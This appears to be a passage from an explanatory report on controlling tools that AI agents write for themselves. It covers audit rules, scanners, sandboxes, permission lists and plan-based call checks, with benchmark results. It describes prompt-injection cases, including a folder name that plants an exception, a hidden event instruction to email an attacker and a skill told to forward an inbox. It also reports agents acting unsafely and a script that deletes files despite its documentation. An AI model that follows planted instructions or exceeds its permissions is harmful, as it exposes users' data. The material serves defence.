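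The audit standard doesn't list the fields that a log must contain. A clinic could record that its agent's account read the patient table at 10:14, without naming the tool or its version, and argue that it had complied. The rule's six-year retention period applies to the documentation that the rule requires, but whether that includes every raw access log is debatable.

The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, and it defines users to include entities as well as people. It's unclear whether an agent counts as an entity, and even less clear whether each of its tools does. In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter version that would require organisations to keep a written inventory of the technology they use, including software. Under that proposal, a clinic would have to decide whether to list a function that its agent had just written.

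## Limiting what a self-built tool can do

Good records let a company find out what a tool did. To prevent harm, the company can restrict the tool while a model writes it, before it enters the library, while it runs, and when an agent reuses it for something new.

### Writing tools without live data

A model doesn't need real employee records to write a function that counts logons. Audit-LLM's Tool Builder works from a few sample entries, which a company could make up. A builder that never sees live data can't copy it into the code or documentation, or follow instructions hidden in it. For example, an employee who expects an investigation could name a folder "approved backup, exclude from transfer checks", and a model that reads the name while writing `flag_bulk_transfers` might add the exception.

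However, made-up samples contain only what their author thought of. Most of the models that wrote Amazon's warehouse tools did better when given the format of the real data. A company can share facts about its data without sharing the records. For example, a program could report that dates put the month first, that 2% of rows lack a computer name, and that some accounts go unused for a year. With this information, the builder can write a tool that handles unused accounts when computing an average.

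Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027), in *TRUSS*, a paper for a conference next July, also run each draft on invented data. Their system generates skills in a loop:

1. A model writes a skill, and a checker reads it against nine safety properties. These include staying within authorised data, leaving nothing behind after the task, and reporting results that match what happened.
2. If the skill passes, an agent tries it in a disposable workspace filled with synthetic data. Commands have no network access, and web requests go to mock services.
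3. A broker checks every action before it takes effect. A blocked action still counts as a violation, because the skill led the agent to attempt it.
4. A model revises the part of the skill that caused the violation. The revised skill gets a new hash and goes through every check again.

If the system runs out of attempts, it marks the skill as uncertified and lists the unresolved problems. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished skills on 187 tasks:

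| Condition | Tasks completed | Safety tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| Skill written by the model alone | 29.9% | 75.4% |
| Skill from TRUSS | 52.9% | 100% |

The perfect safety score is weaker evidence because it comes from the same kind of broker records that the system uses to revise its skills. In another experiment, a separate program judged whether attacks hidden in 155 existing skills succeeded. TRUSS's repairs cut successful attacks from 60 to 30 when GPT-5.5 ran the skills and from 72 to 46 when GPT-5.4 ran them, and introduced no new successful attacks. With GPT-5.5, the repaired skills completed 98 tasks, but 16 of those runs also carried out the attack.

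A loop like this would catch a draft of `logon_frequency` that opened the email archive, because the broker would receive the request. It would catch the wrong average only if the synthetic data included a dormant account and someone had worked out the right answer.

### Scanning and testing before admission

A static scanner checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it. A scan takes only a few seconds and can detect an unpacking function that writes files to whatever paths the archive specifies. But it can't detect that ten megabytes is a bad threshold for customer lists.

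Scanners also raise many false alarms, because useful tools open files and contact servers just as harmful ones do. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scanner set-ups with its own system, which tests skills by running them. The table shows results for five of the eight on one benchmark.

| Method | Harmful skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
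| SkillSpector, rules only | 82.1% | 28.4% | 2 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 79.1% | 30.5% | 4 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 51 |
| Skill Vetter, a model reading the skill | 97.0% | 42.9% | 19 |
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 119 |

SkillSentry first reads a skill to look for behaviour that goes beyond its stated purpose, then designs a test to trigger that behaviour. The test may include a decoy, such as a fake password file that the task doesn't require. An agent does the same task with and without the skill, both with and without the decoy. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the harmful effect occurs during the test, occurs only with the skill, and isn't needed for the task.

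In one case, according to a skill's documentation, its clean-up script would ask before deleting temporary files. Skill Vetter relied on this description and passed the skill. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without giving permission, and the script deleted them.

Running a tool doesn't help much unless someone has first worked out what to test. When Li and colleagues removed the reading step, SkillSentry found only 8% of the harmful skills on this benchmark, because ordinary tasks seldom triggered the hidden behaviour. Accidental flaws also require specific tests. The unpacking function needs to be tested with an archive that lists a location outside the chosen folder, and `logon_frequency` with a dormant account.

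The extra checking uses a lot of tokens. SkillSentry used about 195,000 per skill, while the earlier example assumed that building `logon_frequency` took 20,000. If the tool's total included a test that size, it would break even with a 400-token throwaway script after about 830 uses instead of 77. A single function should need less testing than a whole skill, but if tools are checked thoroughly, it is clearly better to keep a small library of frequently used ones.

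### Models and people as reviewers

Estimates of how well models review code vary widely. In the TRUSS experiments, a model asked directly for a verdict detected only 19% of the 84 skills that contained injected instructions, and more than half of its warnings were false. In the SkillSentry comparison, Cisco's scanner, used with a model, detected 97% of the harmful skills on one benchmark but 5% on another. A company therefore has to test its reviewing model on tools with known flaws before relying on it.

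High detection rates can also be misleading when most tools are harmless. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 tools are harmful. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner with a model would flag about 49 of them along with 510 harmless ones, so 91% of its warnings would be false. Anyone checking those warnings would soon be tempted to dismiss them. SkillSentry would flag 48 harmful tools and 39 harmless ones, a much more manageable list.

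These benchmarks mostly contain skills that someone made harmful on purpose. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system closer to the case of self-built tools. Its agents write small programs that check whether another agent's planned actions are safe, and save them for reuse. Before a program enters the library, the system runs it in a sandbox, and an auditor model checks it for ten types of security weakness. If the auditor finds one, the system repairs the program.

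These programs exist to improve safety, but over 20% of the first versions written by DeepSeek and GPT-4o had one of the weaknesses. The audit reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. A model also did the measuring, again using ten weakness categories, so the figures don't show how many other flaws remained, such as a wrong threshold.

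The most obvious safeguard is human approval, which the security researcher Michael Bargury proposed in comments on Anthropic's 2025 post about code execution. If models write their own tools, Bargury asks, "why do we immediately need to let them execute them?" Under his proposal, people would review new tools, and agents could then use the approved ones freely within set boundaries.

Bargury says the idea might interfere with caching, which lets a provider reuse its earlier processing when a prompt begins with the same text, such as a fixed list of tools. It also might not suit simple agents that make only two or three tool calls, which Bargury considers by far the most common kind.

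Bargury gives no figure for the delay. If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes per function and an agent writes five in one investigation, review adds an hour and a quarter, or an overnight wait if the agent finishes at 6 p.m. That delay hardly matters in an investigation that lasts weeks, but it would be far too long for a warehouse alarm. Amazon avoids the problem by having people approve its tools before an alarm goes off. In urgent cases, a company could let the agent run throwaway code once, since the code at least appears in the transcript, and require review before the agent saves it.

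It's less clear how many flaws a human reviewer would catch. The researchers who examined 812 model-written bug repairs by hand found faults that every available test had missed, so careful reading can help. But they were looking for faults as part of a study, whereas an employee with forty functions to approve may read the first few and approve the rest unread. The TRUSS, SkillSentry and EVOLVE experiments measured programs and models, not human reviewers, so they don't show how common this is. A company should assume that some approvals will be careless and set limits that still work when they are.

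### Sandboxes and permission lists

A tool in a sandbox still needs data to work on, and a permission list can restrict what it does with that data.

Such limits can work without slowing the agent much. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in four risky situations, in which they acted unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs. Simple safeguards eliminated the unsafe behaviour in three of the four. Restricting the agent to a list of tools added 36 seconds but lowered task success by 10%. Checking actions against a policy saved 208 seconds because the agents explored less. But filtering hidden instructions out of the agent's input added 3,219 seconds and reduced unsafe behaviour by only 44%.

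*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies permission lists to skills, much as Android does to phone apps. Each skill comes with a list of actions, such as reading files or posting to the web, and each action is marked as allowed, denied or requiring the user's approval. An entry can also have conditions, such as limiting access to files in the current workspace. When the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard identifies the permission the call needs and checks it against the list. Before the agent runs a script, a small model reads the script to identify the permissions it needs.

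Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three agents, using two versions of a hidden attack for each skill. SkillGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 108 to 58 out of 300. The agents completed 81% of legitimate tasks instead of 87%, and the whole loss came from Codex. Token use rose by about 25%. Codex took almost twice as long per run, while Claude Code became 43% faster because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an attack.

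The tests automatically approved every request on a skill's list, as if the user always said yes. Pan and colleagues consider the measured protection a lower bound, since a real user might refuse some of these requests. But in SkillGuard's design, the user may also have to decide about actions that aren't on the list, which the tests blocked. A user who approved those as well would get less protection than the tests measured.

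Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which requires the same permissions as sending ordinary email. Limiting the skill to a list of approved addresses would stop that. Another was an instruction for a document editor to replace politically sensitive words. File permissions can't prevent this, because permission to edit a file allows harmful edits as well as useful ones.

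Two of the researchers wrote the permission lists by hand from clean versions of the skills. For a self-built tool, it's better to write the list from the task description before any code exists. Having the builder write the list would be easier, but the builder would probably include whatever its code uses. A permission list is much easier to review than code. A manager who can't read Python can still see that a tool for counting logons doesn't need permission to open emails.

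### A permission list for the logon counter

For `logon_frequency`, the list could look like this:

```
purpose:  compare one employee's logons on a day with the daily average
read:     table "logons", columns "date" and "activity",
          only rows for the employee named in the call
write:    nothing
network:  none
run:      no other programs, tools or models
result:   a date, a whole number below 1,000,
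          and an average below 1,000 with one decimal
```

The data store enforces the reading rules. The sandbox blocks writing, network access and other programs, and the harness rejects any result in the wrong format. Because the data store selects the rows, the function no longer has to search for the employee's name.

| Fault | Effect of the list |
|---|---|
| `read_log` also loads the copied entries for 12 May | The data store provides only the main table, so employee 4417's count is four instead of eight |
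| The function reads the records of all 1,000 employees | It gets one employee's rows |
| A careless rewrite opens the email archive | The data store denies access |
| The code sends logons to an outside address | The sandbox has no network connection |
| A log entry contains instructions for the model | The result has no room for text, so the model never reads them |
| The average counts only days with a logon | None: the wrong average passes |

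The list would have prevented the mistake that got employee 4417 dismissed. Even a malicious version of the tool could reveal only about 23 bits per call, the most that two numbers of this size can carry.

The wrong average passes because the function computes it from permitted data and returns it in the permitted format. For the dormant account, the tool still reports four logons against an average of 4.0. The list also makes the error harder to fix. The correct average depends on the number of days in the log, but a day without a logon leaves no row, and the function can no longer see other employees' rows. The company would have to add the log's first and last dates to the list. For a log covering a year, the average would be 4/365, or 0.0 to one decimal, and the four logons would stand out.

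Strict limits can also hide evidence. Without the column of computer names, no version of this tool can detect that someone has been using the finance director's computer. An investigator who wants to check for this must request that column, and someone must decide whether the request is reasonable.

### Letting a compiler enforce the limits

Some limits can apply before a tool runs. A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and in many languages it first checks that the parts of the program fit together. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to control code written by a model. The surrounding program specifies the type of result required, such as a whole number, and the model writes code to produce it. The compiler then checks the code against the data and functions available at that point in the program. If it finds an error, none of the code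 runs, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where a number is required. Ordinary Python would change the balance before the problem was detected. LACUNA's compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. This is especially useful for tools that change files or records.

LACUNA runs on the programming language Scala, which has an optional feature for tracking permissions. To read a file or contact a server, code needs a value that represents permission to do so. If the surrounding program doesn't provide the value for network access, code that tries to use the network won't compile. The compiler also stops code from keeping a permission for later use.

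The same feature can keep sensitive data away from the model that writes the program. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a confidential contract. The program puts the text in a wrapper so that only functions with no access to files, the network or the screen can work on it, and their results stay in the wrapper too. A model on a supplier's servers can write the program without seeing the contract, while a trusted model on the user's machine reads the text. A company could analyse employees' emails in the same way.

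When Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA with planted instructions, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 with o4-mini. An attack can still work if it misuses a permission that the task needs.

The drawback is that models have to write code the compiler accepts. On a research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the system needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. In simulated customer service for a retailer, it rejected 22.4%. On telecom problems, it rejected 89% of the code from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

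Across all the customer-service tasks, DeepSeek solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's result as on par with the ordinary agent's. Most agent software is written in Python, which doesn't offer these guarantees. Even in Scala, the company has to turn on a safe mode that stops code from getting around the compiler, for example by launching another program.

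Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that code can pass every check and still use the wrong algorithm. The faulty `logon_frequency` returns the correct types, a whole number and a decimal, so it would compile.

### Checking each call against a plan

A permission list sets the same limits on a tool in every task, so it can allow a call that has nothing to do with the current task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) checks calls against a plan. Before the agent reads any data, a model turns the user's request into an "intent graph", which lists the tools the task should need, some of the values they may receive and the order of the steps. An ordinary program then compares each call with the graph.

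In one test, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the agent tries to follow it. The check blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

Making the plan takes about 3.6 seconds, and each check takes a few millionths of a second. Shavit replayed old records of an agent at work to see which calls the system would have stopped:

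| Check | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the simple list of tools, while the later checks mostly add false alarms. In one of the benchmark's own methods, a model selects the relevant tools before the agent starts. This let 6.5% of attacks through without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark's method ran with a live agent.

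To reduce false alarms, Shavit let the agent look up the user's own data without a check, on the grounds that an attack does damage when the agent changes or sends something. With this exception and no rule about order, the system blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks reach a harmful step. A reasoning model then reviewed the flagged calls and cleared a quarter of the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones.

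All these records come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on GPT-5.2 in a small live test, none of 20 attempts worked even without a defence. The method might still help against better attacks, but the replay doesn't show how much it would help a current agent.

Shavit decided which calls could skip the check by reading the descriptions of all 69 tools in advance and sorting them by hand. Of these, 44 only read the user's data, 24 changed or sent something, and one fetched web pages, which can leak data through the address it requests. Nobody can do this in advance for a tool that an agent writes halfway through a task, and the tool's description may also be wrong. For example, `logon_frequency` sounds like a harmless lookup, but its code could also change or send data.

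An enforced permission list could replace the manual sorting. If the sandbox prevents a tool from writing files, using the network or calling other tools, the harness can safely treat it as a lookup, regardless of its description. Shavit didn't test this.

The plan would also have to change when a new tool appears, which is riskier than making the first plan. Shavit's planning model relies on the user's request and a trusted list of tools, so hidden instructions can't influence it. By the time the agent writes a new tool, it may already have read something malicious, which could then influence the planner through the tool's definition. This is another reason to keep the tool builder away from live data.

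### Checking a tool again before reuse

A tool may pass every check for its first task and still be wrong for the next one. In their work on misevolution, Shao and colleagues propose a static scan when a tool enters the library and a review by a model before an agent reuses the tool in a new context. They say they haven't tested this proposal.

EVOLVE comes fairly close to doing so. When it finds a saved program that fits a new case, it merges the program with newly written code, runs the result on the case and audits it again. In many settings, over half of its tools build on earlier ones, so the second audit runs often. But the reported results don't separate new programs from merged ones. The audit also looks mainly for insecure code, whereas Shao and colleagues want to know whether the tool is safe for its new purpose. For example, a function that removes names and phone numbers could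 pass EVOLVE's audit and still leave ages and postcodes in a table of medical records.

Reminding the agent to be careful is not enough. The reminder that Liu and colleagues tried had little effect on self-built tools overall. Kimi K2's unsafe rate rose from 40% to 52%, though with 25 cases per model, that is only three more cases.

Part of the second check doesn't require a model. When someone approves a tool for a dataset, the harness could store the names and types of the dataset's columns, then stop if a new table has different ones. The medical table would fail this test because it has columns for age and postcode that the customer database lacked. A person would then decide whether the tool is still suitable. The comparison takes almost no time and would also catch some changes in data format.

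The log wouldn't reveal a new purpose for data with the same columns. If a manager uses `flag_bulk_transfers` on the video editors, the log looks the same as it did for the salespeople. The harness could compare the manager's request with the purpose in the tool's approval record and ask for a new approval when the department changes. It shouldn't ask before every call, because people would soon approve the requests without reading them.

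When a check finds a flaw, the company should be able to go back to an earlier version quickly. Amazon's engineers can do this by changing a setting. The old version needs its own permission list back, since the new list may allow more than the old code should have. It also has to pass the current tests before it runs again, because the old code may now be wrong if, for example, a data source has since switched from percentages to decimals.

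Returning to an earlier version of a tool can also restore an old mistake. Suppose a new version of `logon_frequency` fixes the average for dormant accounts but crashes on leap days. If the company returns to the previous version, dormant accounts will wrongly look normal again. The library should therefore list each version's known flaws in the tool's definition, where the agent will see them. If no version is good enough, the company can withdraw the tool and let the agent write throwaway code until someone fixes the tool.
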